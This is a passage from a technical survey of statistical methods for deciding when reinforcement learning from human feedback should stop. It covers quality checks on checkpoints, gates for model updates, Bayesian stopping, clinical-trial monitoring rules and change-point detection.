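The starting model is the easiest reference, because it never changes and raters have already compared every checkpoint with it. But comparing against it cannot reveal the loss of something the policy learned during training. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a success rate that rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and then falls to 0.26. A test against the starting model with a tolerance of 0.05 would not flag the fall, because 0.26 is within 0.05 of 0.30. An alarm test against the starting model would miss the decline in the hypothetical run for the same reason.

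Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one can miss overoptimisation, because it is gradual. In the hypothetical run, the largest fall in win rate between neighbouring checkpoints is 0.019, from checkpoint 19 to checkpoint 20. With a tolerance of 0.02 and unlimited labels, a continuation test against the previous checkpoint would correctly approve every checkpoint while the win rate fell by 0.10 in total.

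The best checkpoint so far is the reference that most closely fits the definition of overoptimisation, but nobody knows which checkpoint is best. The highest observed win rate is usually inflated by luck. If ten checkpoints all had a true win rate of 0.62, the highest observed rate among them would average about 0.67, and an alarm test that used this figure would stop healthy runs too often. The developer therefore needs fresh labels to estimate the win rate of the chosen reference.

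These labels give the test more power if raters compare the new checkpoint's answers directly with the reference's, instead of comparing both with the starting model's. If raters' preferences follow the same logistic model that reward models use, checkpoint 10 would beat checkpoint 20 in about 60% of direct comparisons, and 200 such comparisons would detect the decline with about 89% power. The indirect method uses 400 comparisons and has 65% power.

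The reference also has to change when training finds a better policy. Ma and Wu replace it only when the lower confidence bound on the new policy's advantage is at least zero. With the stated probability, the reference then never gets worse, but it may never incorporate improvements that are too small to establish.

### Small permitted losses add up

Drug researchers call a continuation test with a tolerance a non-inferiority test, and they call the tolerance a margin. A margin is often necessary, since no finite number of labels can show that two equally good models are exactly equal. But applying it repeatedly is dangerous because the permitted losses add up. If each checkpoint is compared with the previous one, a margin of 0.01 permits a total loss of 0.20 over 20 steps, even if every approval is correct. That is enough to take a policy from a win rate of 0.62 to 0.42, well below the starting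 model.

Medical statisticians call this gradual loss bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software whose maker keeps proposing updates. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was no more than 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one.

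In one simulation, the proposals slowly got worse. Each was 0.025 worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from one proposal to the next. In another, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then switched between worsening and improving every ten steps. The table gives final specificity under six approval policies. Final sensitivity was almost the same.

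| Policy | Rule for approving an update | Slow decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | never | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Blind | always | not reported | 0.712 |
| Baseline | acceptable compared with the first model | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Reset | acceptable compared with the last approved model | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| BAC | acceptable compared with all approved models, within an error budget | 0.781 | 0.799 |
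| BABR | as BAC, but proven improvements earn back some budget | 0.782 | 0.799 |

Reset suffered from bio-creep in the slow decline, approving almost nine updates on average, because it tested each update only against its predecessor. Baseline resisted that decline but did badly when the proposals improved before getting worse, because a model could lose much of the improvement and still look acceptable next to the first one. The second pattern is more worrying for reinforcement learning, where quality also rises before it falls. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations because they compared each update with every model approved so far.

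BAC controls the expected number of bad approvals, which Feng and colleagues limited to 0.2 in any window of 15 steps. If the window had covered the software's whole lifetime, the policy would have used up its error budget without regaining any of it, until it could approve hardly anything.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two other defences, a fixed reference or a cumulative budget for permitted losses. The cumulative budget is impractical for small steps. Dividing a total tolerance of 0.02 among 20 checkpoints leaves a margin of 0.001 for each. To approve an equally good checkpoint with 80% power at that margin, raters would need to compare each of the two checkpoints with the starting model about 2.9 million times. A single margin of 0.02 against a fixed reference needs about 7,300 comparisons.

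### Certifying frozen checkpoints

A developer who wants to choose freely among approved checkpoints after training needs a guarantee that covers all of them together. Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide one in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* for models that learn to run efficient searches. They aim to certify checkpoints whose probability of success exceeds a target q*.

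Before evaluating checkpoint m, they assign it a share α_m of the total error rate α, so that the shares sum to at most α. They freeze the checkpoint, draw fresh test cases, and start a new e-process at 1 to test the null hypothesis that the checkpoint's success probability is at most q*. If the e-process reaches 1/α_m, they certify the checkpoint.

Once a checkpoint is frozen, its success probability is fixed, whatever happened earlier in training. If that probability is at most q*, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false certificate to α_m. These chances sum to at most α, so with probability at least 1 − α, every certified checkpoint has a success probability above q*, and the developer can pick any of them for any reason. The proof assumes nothing about how quality changes from one checkpoint to the next, so it holds even if the training curve rises and falls. The guarantee does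 not cover checkpoints that failed to earn a certificate, which may be good or bad.

In the hypothetical run, splitting a 5% error rate equally among the checkpoints gives each a threshold of 400. With 200 comparisons and a bet of λ = 0.4, checkpoint 10 would be certified as better than the starting model roughly half the time. Russo and colleagues point out that a developer who expects later checkpoints to be better can give them larger shares of the error rate. That would be a mistake in an overoptimised run, where quality peaks and then falls. A developer who expects the peak between checkpoints 8 and 12 could instead give those five checkpoints 1% each and the rest nothing, which lowers their threshold to 100 and raises checkpoint 10's chance of certification to nearly three quarters. If the peak comes elsewhere, the test loses power, but the error guarantee still holds.

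A checkpoint can be certified as better than the starting model and still be far from the peak. Raising the target win rate from 0.50 to 0.55 would make the certificate more informative. But even with the best choice of bet and equal shares, checkpoint 10 would need about 600 comparisons on average instead of about 210.

A method that needs less data is to carry one e-process over from checkpoint to checkpoint, as Russo, Welch and Pacchiano did in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025). But a rejection then shows only that at least one checkpoint so far has met the target. Certifying a later checkpoint requires assuming persistence, meaning that quality does not fall below the target after reaching it. Overoptimisation violates this assumption if it lowers quality that far. In the hypothetical run, for example, checkpoints 8 to 14 would meet a target of 0.60 and checkpoint 20 would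 not, but the e-process crossing its threshold would not distinguish between them.

### Gates for model updates

In 2026, several groups tried using continuation tests as gates that a proposed update must pass before it replaces the current system. *PACE* (2026) runs a separate e-process for each update with a threshold of 1/α, which limits the error rate per decision but not over a whole run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) instead uses one fixed error budget for all updates.

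A statistically valid gate can still be useless if it rejects every update. Ma and Wu simulated a robot that learns ten pushing tasks in turn, and required each update to improve the current task without losing more than 0.05 on earlier ones. They tested several gates on the same 256 updates. A gate based on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible scores, admitted none, with either 2,000 or 20,000 test episodes per update. A gate based on paired checks admitted 31.6% with 2,000 episodes and 89% with 20,000. Neither gate admitted an update that broke the requirements.

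The paired gate runs both policies on the same test case and counts how often only one succeeds. If an update leaves an old skill unchanged, there are no such cases, and 117 pairs are enough to show that the loss is below 0.05. A bound based on Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use this agreement and needs 4,229 pairs. The paired gate should also need fewer pairs on programming or mathematics tasks, where two neighbouring checkpoints will often pass and fail the same tests. The reduction will probably be smaller for open-ended answers, where raters often prefer one answer even when the two checkpoints are equally good.

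When its decisions affected later learning, even the paired gate missed 60% of the opportunities for a valid update at 2,000 episodes, and the final policy succeeded 60% of the time. A policy that accepted every update, and trained on stored examples of old tasks to avoid forgetting them, reached 100%. The simulated robot made only one movement per task, so these results are weak evidence of how much performance a language model would lose with such a gate.

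Zhang and colleagues had the same shortage of data with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. With 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a tolerance of 0.03, their gate rejected every proposed update, including those in a second set of runs where further training had raised average accuracy.

Reusing test data can relieve the shortage, but repeated reuse lets a system adapt to the test set. The REUSE method in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) handles this by telling the system only whether an update passed, and by dividing the error rate among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. With one candidate per round and five updates accepted so far, a test in round 20 gets a share of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. But the required sample grows with the logarithm of 1/share, so it is only about 3.4 times as large as it would be with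 an equal share of 0.25%.

In a test of REUSE, a language model proposed changes to a classifier over 200 rounds, in 30 runs with 2,000 reused test examples. Always accepting the best-scoring candidate led to 75 false promotions, about a fifth of the total, and improved accuracy by 7.04 percentage points. REUSE made no false promotions and improved accuracy by 7.02 points. Dividing the error rate equally among all 1,600 possible tests also prevented false promotions, but improved accuracy by only 2.35 points. REUSE looks promising for reinforcement learning with automatic tests, because the training algorithm never needs the test results. The saving is much smaller with human raters, because someone has to judge the new answers from each checkpoint.

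A gate that checks only whether an update improves one quantity can let another get worse. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studied language-model agents that analyse data and decide, for instance, whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. An update can help such an agent find more true effects by making it more likely to declare an effect whether or not one exists. In every run of the drug example, a gate that required only more statistical power let through agents with false-positive rates above the 5% limit. The paper's own gate tests each new version on freshly simulated data with no real effect. Each test's share of the error budget shrinks as the inverse square of the update number, so the total stays bounded however many updates arrive.

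Without a gate, false-positive rates reached 9.8% in the drug example and 18.3% in the product-launch example. The gate kept both rates at or below 4.5%, while the agents retained 82% and 96% of the power that an ideal selection of updates would have achieved. The simulated data used here cost almost nothing, but the corresponding evidence in reinforcement learning from human feedback is gold labels, which cost more.

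### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would object that a fixed error rate ignores what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that quality has fallen, given the labels and the developer's prior beliefs. If a false stop costs F and a late stop costs L, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − q)F and continuing has an expected cost of qL. The developer should therefore stop when

q > F / (F + L).

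Suppose a developer at checkpoint 17 starts with even odds that the win rate is unchanged since the peak or has fallen by 0.05. Observing a fall of 0.05 then raises q to about 63%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should stop, even though the p-value is about 15% and a 5% alarm test would not stop training. If a false stop is three times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 75% and training should continue. The developer can use the same reasoning to decide whether to collect another label. Russo and colleagues train their search models this way in both papers, with a penalty for each query and a reward for a correct final answer.

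Several experiments support the objection. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared a gate that allows a 5% error rate on each update with a stricter gate that allows 5% over the whole run. In simulations, the stricter gate reduced the share of runs with any false approval from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But at least 98.7% of this reduction came from runs whose only false approvals were updates with no effect. The stricter gate also rejected more useful updates and ended with lower performance. In a separate test on numerical integration, screening each update on eight examples led to a false approval in 76.5% of runs, and all of those runs included a harmful one. A strict gate prevented every false approval but needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. So the value of a gate depends heavily on how many of the proposed updates are harmful.

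Feng and colleagues found a similar loss when the software's maker trained on more and more data. Average specificity over the whole period was 0.928 when everything was approved and 0.858 under BAC.

A developer can also choose a good checkpoint with far fewer labels than a certificate requires. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on choosing among nine saved checkpoints in each of 39 runs. On average, the checkpoint with the highest proxy score was 0.129 less accurate than the best one. Using 64 verified labels per run to correct the proxy scores reduced the gap to 0.028. Those 64 labels amount to about seven per checkpoint, too few to certify a modest improvement.

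The usual objection to the Bayesian rule is that it depends on an accurate prior. The guarantee in Russo and colleagues' search method holds on average over tasks drawn from the assumed distribution. A developer who underestimates how often runs decline will repeatedly stop late, and may not notice without more gold labels. A certificate from an e-process, by contrast, limits false approvals whatever the true win rate is. It is also hard to agree on how bad a false stop is relative to a late one, especially when a false stop hurts the developer and most of the harm from a late one falls on users.

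The two approaches can be combined. Prior beliefs can guide the size of the bets and the shares α_m without weakening the guarantee, and the consequences of errors can guide the choice of α. The Bayesian case seems strongest for deciding whether to stop training, because the developer can return to a saved checkpoint and loses mainly compute. Releasing a model is harder to undo, so it is worth collecting more labels for that decision to limit false approvals.

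## What do the stopping rules of clinical trials offer?

Patients join a clinical trial over months or years, and doctors should not keep giving them a treatment once it is clearly worse. Testing after every patient is rarely practical, so most trials that can stop early use a group sequential design. Statisticians analyse all the data collected so far at a few planned points, called looks, and the trial stops if the result crosses a boundary set in advance. The same design suits a frozen checkpoint whose labels arrive in batches.

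### Five looks at one checkpoint

Suppose raters will make up to 200 comparisons between a checkpoint and the starting model, and the developer looks after every 40. The null hypothesis is that the checkpoint's win rate is at most 0.5. After n comparisons, the developer calculates

z = (wins − n/2) / (√n / 2),

which is the number of wins above half, measured in standard deviations. A single test with the 2.5% one-sided error rate usual in medicine rejects the null when z exceeds 1.96. With five looks the boundary has to be higher. The table takes the two best-known boundaries from SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), lecture slides from a summer school for medical researchers, and converts them into wins.

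| Comparisons | Pocock boundary | Wins needed (Pocock) | O'Brien–Fleming boundary | Wins needed (O'Brien–Fleming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.413 | 28 | 4.562 | 35 |
| 80 | 2.413 | 51 | 3.226 | 55 |
| 120 | 2.413 | 74 | 2.634 | 75 |
| 160 | 2.413 | 96 | 2.281 | 95 |
| 200 | 2.413 | 118 | 2.040 | 115 |

Pocock's rule uses the same boundary at every look, which spreads the risk of a false rejection fairly evenly over the trial. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the look number. In this example, this means requiring the same lead at every look, 30 more wins than losses. A useless checkpoint will almost never gain that lead in 40 comparisons, so nearly all of the permitted error is left for the later looks. For a trial with three looks, *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online textbook, reports that Pocock's rule uses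 1.10, 0.79 and 0.60 percentage points of the permitted 2.5%, while O'Brien and Fleming's uses 0.03, 0.69 and 1.78.

Saving most of the allowed false-positive error for the final analysis preserves power. In an example from SISCER with 90% power, a trial without early looks needs 165 patients per group. With four looks, it needs 168 under an O'Brien–Fleming type of boundary and 195 under a Pocock type. Pocock himself recommends against his rule. Many doctors find it hard to accept that a trial that runs to the end with z = 2.2 fails under this rule, when the same data would be significant in an ordinary test.

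Pocock's rule makes more sense for rating checkpoints, where the average sample size matters more than the maximum. With three looks and a treatment as good as the planners hoped, Pocock trials use on average 72% of the sample that a fixed-size trial would need, compared with 80% for O'Brien–Fleming.

### Looks at irregular times

Both rules assume equally spaced looks, but raters finish late and evaluation jobs fail. Lan and DeMets solved this problem in 1983 by planning how fast to use up the error rate instead of when to look. Let t be the fraction of the maximum sample collected so far. A spending function α*(t) gives the total probability of a false rejection allowed by that point. It rises from 0 at the start to the full error rate at t = 1. The most popular one imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, and for a one-sided 2.5% test it is

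α*(t) = 2[1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At each look, the developer sets the boundary so that the chance of crossing it now, without having crossed earlier, equals the rise in α* since the last look.

SISCER gives an example with looks at 29%, 55% and 100% of the data. With 200 comparisons, those looks come after 58, 110 and 200 comparisons. The function allows a total error of 0.003% by the first look, 0.25% by the second and 2.5% by the third, which gives z-score boundaries of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97. The checkpoint therefore needs at least 45 wins out of 58, 70 out of 110 or 114 out of 200.

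The method has two conditions. *Early Stopping*, a set of online notes on experimental design, points out that the developer must fix the maximum sample size in advance, because t is a fraction of it. The number of looks can vary, but neither their number nor their timing may depend on the results. A developer who sees z just below the boundary and asks for another look ten comparisons later gets an extra chance to cross it when a little luck would be enough, whereas the calculation assumes that the look would have happened anyway. Betting tests need neither condition, but in exchange they have lower power.

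### Stopping for futility

A trial can also stop for futility, when it has little chance of reaching a significant result by its planned end. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis at the end of the trial, given the data so far and an assumed true effect.

Suppose the developer plans one final test after 200 comparisons, with 115 wins needed, and checks progress at the halfway point. The checkpoint has won 52 of its first 100 comparisons, so it needs at least 63 of the next 100. If its true win rate is 0.6, as the developer hoped, the probability of that is 31%. If the true rate is 0.52, as observed so far, the probability is about 2%. For other kinds of score there is a general formula. Let B = z√t, let c be the final boundary and let θ be the value of z expected at the end under the assumed effect. Then

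conditional power = Φ( (B + θ(1 − t) − c) / √(1 − t) ).

Here t = 0.5, B = 0.28, c = 2.04 and θ = 2.83 for a win rate of 0.6, which again gives 31%.

Conditional power, the chance that a test will succeed given the results so far, depends on the win rate assumed for the remaining comparisons. Using the hoped-for rate favors the checkpoint, while using the observed rate relies on a noisy estimate. Even with the hoped-for rate, stopping early saves many labels. Suppose the developer stops at the halfway point if conditional power at a win rate of 0.6 is below 20%, which means dropping any checkpoint that has won 50 or fewer of its first 100 comparisons. This rule drops 54% of checkpoints that are no better than the starting model, and it lowers the power to detect a win rate of 0.6 by only about 0.3 percentage points, from 79%. It also provides a stopping point for unpromising checkpoints,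 which a betting test without a lower boundary lacks.

A futility rule prevents a few false rejections, because some useless checkpoints that started badly would have recovered by luck. A binding design lowers the boundary for success to account for this, so its error rate holds only if the developer obeys every futility stop. A non-binding design makes no such adjustment, and the developer can ignore the futility rule without raising the error rate above its limit. In the example, the futility rule would prevent only about 1% of false rejections, so making it binding would gain almost nothing. A non-binding rule is the better choice because developers will sometimes want to overrule a futility stop.

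### Why trials stop sooner for harm

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which SISCER uses as a case study, is the closest medical parallel to overoptimisation. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and regulators had approved three drugs because they suppressed the irregular beats. The trial tested whether the drugs also prevented sudden death. Doctors were so confident in the drugs that the investigators proposed to test only for benefit, at a 5% error rate. The monitoring board insisted on a 2.5% error rate and later added an equally strict boundary for harm.

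By April 1989, 48 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests had occurred, 35 of them among patients on the drugs. The z-score was −3.22, past the harm boundary of −2.97, and the board stopped two of the drugs. A second trial continued with the third drug, this time with a 5% error rate for harm and 2.5% for benefit. It ended in 1991, after 15 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests on the drug and three on placebo during the first two weeks of treatment. The trial admitted only patients whose irregular beats a drug had suppressed, so the drugs had improved the proxy in every patient enrolled.

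A trial can reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. A claim of benefit has to persuade other doctors to change what they prescribe, so it needs strong evidence and a good estimate of the size of the benefit. Doctors don't need to know precisely how harmful a drug is to stop giving it to patients. Similarly, a developer could allow a 10% chance of a false stop in the alarm test used during training, but only a 2.5% chance of a false approval before release.

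### The monitoring committee

An independent data monitoring committee reviews the accumulating results, which the investigators usually do not see. The committee typically has three to nine experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist. It meets once or twice a year and advises the trial's sponsor, who makes the final decision but almost always follows the committee's advice.

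This separation protects the data not yet collected. Investigators who knew that the new treatment was ahead might enrol different patients, judge outcomes more favourably, or ask for an extra interim analysis at a convenient time. Even the decision to continue can reveal something about the interim results. According to GMP News' *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests that when a trial's planned sample size increases after an interim analysis, its sites could be told only that enrolment has not yet reached the target.

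The committee should know which group is which. In September 1988, the heart trial's committee saw three events in one group and 19 in the other, but had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs. It decided to continue the trial either way. By its next meeting, seven months later, another 16 patients on the drugs had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with ten on placebo.

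A laboratory could easily copy this arrangement by sending gold labels to a few people who did not design the reward and who tell the training team only whether to continue. If the team sees the labels, it will be tempted to adjust the reward or the learning rate whenever the results are disappointing. After enough adjustments, the team has in effect optimised against the gold labels, so they are no longer an independent check. The committee would have to meet far more often than a medical one, since a training run may last only days or weeks.

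### Early stops exaggerate the effect

A trial that stops at a boundary tends to overstate the effect that made it stop, because a result is more likely to cross the boundary when chance has inflated it. In a simulation from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, with ten looks and a true effect of 0.35, the average estimate among trials that reached significance was 0.53. The table of boundaries shows the same problem for Pocock's rule, which accepts a checkpoint at the first look only if it has won at least 28 of 40 comparisons, a measured win rate of at least 0.70. A checkpoint whose true win rate is 0.60 has a 13% chance of being accepted at that look, and if it is, its measured rate will be at least ten percentage points too high.

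*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but did not stop early for benefit. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment, divided by the risk without it) was 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early. If the other trials found a 20% reduction in risk, the trials that stopped early would typically report about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events. After accounting for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the gap.

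Statisticians objected strongly. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, pointed out that a trial's results determined which of the two groups it fell into, so a gap was inevitable. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a subset of its results, and that leaving the stopped trials out of an average would create a real bias. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that stopped trials overestimate benefit, but said that known corrections could fix this and that the overestimation was a poor reason to keep patients on an inferior treatment. Bassler and colleagues replied that the ratio was still 0.85 when they compared the stopped trials with all trials, stopped ones included, and that hardly anyone reported corrected estimates.

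The critics are right that 0.71 does not measure how much early stopping distorts medical knowledge as a whole. But a developer with one run that has stopped at a boundary has the kind of result that Bassler and colleagues selected, and should expect its measured quality to be too high. Goodman and colleagues recommend shrinking such an estimate towards values that other studies make plausible. If the checkpoint is frozen, a simpler remedy is to collect fresh comparisons after the stop and report only those. Likewise, after a stop for harm, the measured fall is probably too large. Picking the best of many checkpoints causes a similar overestimate. A confidence sequence remains valid at the moment of stopping, but its centre is still likely to be biased.

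### Trials monitored by betting

Since 2025, several groups have tried to use betting tests in trials. In *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (Zampieri, 2026), the sceptic sees each patient's outcome and then bets on which treatment the patient received. In a worked example, 35.0% of treated patients and 40.4% of untreated patients have died so far. The next patient dies, so the sceptic bets 52.7% of the money on the untreated group and the rest on the treated group. Wealth is multiplied by 1.054 if the patient was untreated and by 0.946 if the patient was treated. If the treatment has no effect, the outcome is independent of the coin toss that assigned the treatment, so wealth cannot grow on average.

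This guarantee needs no assumptions about how outcomes are distributed. An evaluation of checkpoints could use the same method if software randomizes which model's answer the rater sees first. The null hypothesis would then be that no rating depends on which model wrote the answer.

Zampieri's default method had much less power than an ordinary test. In simulated trials large enough to give the ordinary test 80% power, it had 47–50%, and in trials large enough for 90%, it had 64–65%. When it rejected the null hypothesis, it usually did so about halfway through the trial. Part of the loss of power comes from cautious betting, since the method starts without any assumed effect and places no real bets on the first 50 patients.

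In *Adaptive Clinical Trials Based on Design-Optimal E-Values with Automatic Curtailment*, Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen (2026) recovered the lost power by taking the maximum sample size into account. The bet that maximises expected log wealth is best when the number of comparisons is unlimited, but it can be useless when few remain. Suppose wealth is 12 with one comparison left, the threshold is 20, the null win rate is 0.5 and the hoped-for rate is 0.8. Maximising expected log wealth means staking 60%, and a win then brings wealth to only 19.2. Staking two thirds brings it to exactly 20, so the chance of rejecting rises from 0 to 80% if the hoped-for rate is correct.

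Baas and colleagues worked backwards from the last patient to find the best bet for every combination of wealth and patients remaining. They computed one strategy that maximises power, one that minimises the expected sample size, and a third that also stops for futility while keeping power at 80% or more. In a trial of up to 50 patients, testing a success rate of 0.242 against 0.1, the power-maximising and futility strategies at least matched the power of an ordinary test and used fewer patients on average. The bet that maximises log wealth did worse than a standard adaptive design.

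Wealth can also signal futility. Against a null of 0.5, it can at most double with each comparison, so a sceptic with wealth below 0.625 and five comparisons left cannot reach 20. Futility stops in these designs are non-binding, except when an all-or-nothing bet has reduced wealth to zero. The developer then loses the option to extend the test, which is one of the main attractions of betting.

A fixed deadline is a crude way to account for the greater value of early answers. In *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) let the user assign a value to rejecting at each possible time, then look for the bets that maximise the expected value. They prove that the best bet depends only on the time and the current wealth. With a hard deadline and two exact hypotheses, the solution has the same power as the best fixed-sample test. If the value decays exponentially,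 a single constant bet is approximately best, and it approaches the bet that maximises log wealth as the decay slows. Exponential decay seems a natural choice for an alarm test during training, because every step taken after quality starts to fall wastes compute.

Regulators are still working out how much flexibility to allow in trials. In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug rules across countries, endorsed a draft guideline called E20, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), for public consultation. The FDA issued the text that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a non-binding draft marked "Not for implementation". Drug companies broadly praised the draft but objected that adaptive designs seemed to need more justification than ordinary ones, according to Eglovitch (2026), *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest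 fixes to ICH E20 guideline*. Under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, researchers should state why a trial of any design stopped early and who made the decision. Developers could easily report the same about a training run.

### One treatment, many checkpoints

These methods apply almost unchanged to a frozen checkpoint, because it stays fixed during testing, like the treatment in a trial. Over a whole run, each checkpoint is a new treatment, so pooling comparisons across checkpoints has the same flaw as carrying wealth over in a betting test. In the hypothetical run with 20 checkpoints, the pooled z would be about 9 by the end, far beyond any boundary, even though the win rate had been falling for ten checkpoints.

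Futility rules transfer least well, because conditional power assumes that future data will come from the same treatment as past data. The halfway rule described earlier would drop checkpoint 1 about 44% of the time. Dropping the checkpoint is reasonable in those cases, but ending the run is not, because later checkpoints may be better. Forecasting a run requires a model of how quality changes from one checkpoint to the next, which a trial of a fixed treatment doesn't need.

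## Can change-point methods find the moment when true quality starts to fall?

Change-point methods use a simple model in which quality stays constant until some unknown moment, the change point, and then shifts to a new level. The goal is to raise an alarm soon after the change, using only noisy measurements, without raising many false alarms. Statisticians call this problem quickest detection. Much of the early work came from factories, where a machine that has slipped out of adjustment keeps making faulty parts until someone notices.

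In a training run, the measurements are raters' comparisons of the current model with the starting model. Suppose for now that the win rate has held at 0.62 and may suddenly drop to 0.52, which are the levels at the peak and at the end of the hypothetical run. The drop would multiply the probability of a win by 0.52/0.62 = 0.84 and the probability of a loss by 0.48/0.38 = 1.26. Wald's test would keep a running product from the first comparison, multiplying it by 0.84 for each win and 1.26 for each loss. But 1,000 comparisons before the drop would bring the logarithm of the product down to about −20, and it would take roughly another 1,000 after the drop to return to zero.

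### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

E. S. Page's CUSUM rule of 1954 (short for "cumulative sum") solves this by discarding evidence that the run is healthy. If Lₙ is the ratio for the nth comparison, then

Cₙ = Lₙ × max(Cₙ₋₁, 1).

Whenever the product drops below 1, the next comparison starts again from 1. The result is the largest product over all possible starting points, so it measures the evidence for a change at the starting point where that evidence is strongest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is why the method is called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum".

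The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the products from all possible starting points instead of keeping the largest:

Rₙ = Lₙ × (Rₙ₋₁ + 1).

Both start at zero, and both raise an alarm on reaching a threshold A. The table follows them through five comparisons.

| Result | Ratio | Product from the start | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| win | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.54 |
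| loss | 1.26 | 0.89 | 1.26 | 3.21 |
| loss | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.60 | 5.32 |
| loss | 1.26 | 1.42 | 2.02 | 7.98 |

In betting terms, a new sceptic with a wealth of 1 arrives before each comparison and bets that the drop has just happened. CUSUM tracks the wealth of the richest sceptic, and Shiryaev–Roberts tracks the sceptics' total wealth.

The average run length is the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, give a short argument for a lower bound. If nothing has changed, each sceptic's expected wealth stays at 1, so the expected total after n comparisons is n. At the alarm, the expected total likewise equals the expected number of comparisons so far, which is the average run length. The total is then at least the threshold A, so the average run length is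 also at least A. CUSUM never exceeds the Shiryaev–Roberts total, so its average run length at the same threshold is at least as long.

### How quickly any rule can react

The detection delay is the time between the change and the alarm, and it depends partly on when the change happens. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work, explains that no rule with a given average run length has the shortest expected delay for every change point. In 1971 Lorden proposed judging each rule by its longest expected delay over all change points and all possible data before the change. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard.

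For a long average run length γ, the shortest possible worst-case delay is approximately

log γ / D,

where D is the average of log L after the change, or the information per observation. It is the KL divergence between the distributions after and before the change. For the drop from 0.62 to 0.52, D is 0.0207 per comparison, or 4.1 per checkpoint with 200 comparisons. An average run length of 400 checkpoints then allows a delay of about 6.0 / 4.1, or 1.5 checkpoints. Doubling the run length adds only about 0.2 checkpoints, because the delay depends on its logarithm. The size of the drop matters much more. A drop of 0.05 provides about a quarter as much information per checkpoint, so the delay rises to nearly six checkpoints.

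### An average run length is not an error rate

An average run length of 400 checkpoints does not give the chance of a false alarm in one run. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved that for high thresholds the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution. The chance of a false alarm within m checkpoints is therefore about

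1 − exp(−m/γ).

For a run of 20 checkpoints and an average run length of 400, the chance of a false alarm is 4.9%. If a developer set the average run length equal to the number of checkpoints, the chance would be 63%.

*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) uses the same conversion for patients recovering from heart attacks. An average run length of about 1,203 measurements should give a false alarm within 60 measurements in 5% of patients whose potassium level is stable, but 23% of the survivors set off an alarm in that time. The paper concludes that survivors' potassium levels also change, but by less than those of patients who died. Alternatively, the model of a stable patient may have been wrong. A developer who gets too many alarms would find it just as hard to tell whether quality had changed or the model of stable quality was wrong.

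Factories with short production runs have a related problem, because a control chart cannot run longer than production does. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) therefore counts a run of I inspections without an alarm as lasting I + 1, and averages these capped lengths. A typical target is an average of I. The paper describes that as roughly one signal per run, but with 20 inspections and a constant false-alarm risk at each, it gives only about a 9% chance of a false alarm during the run. A developer would do better to set that probability directly.

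### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

A developer who knows the maximum length of the run can limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, prove that for rules of the Shiryaev–Roberts type with threshold A, the chance of a false alarm within m steps is at most m/A. A threshold of 400 therefore guarantees a chance of at most 5% over 20 checkpoints. If the developer knew the only checkpoint at which quality could start to fall, a threshold of 20 would be enough. Not knowing raises the required log evidence by log 20, or 3.0, which delays detection of the sudden drop of 0.10 by about 0.7 checkpoints.

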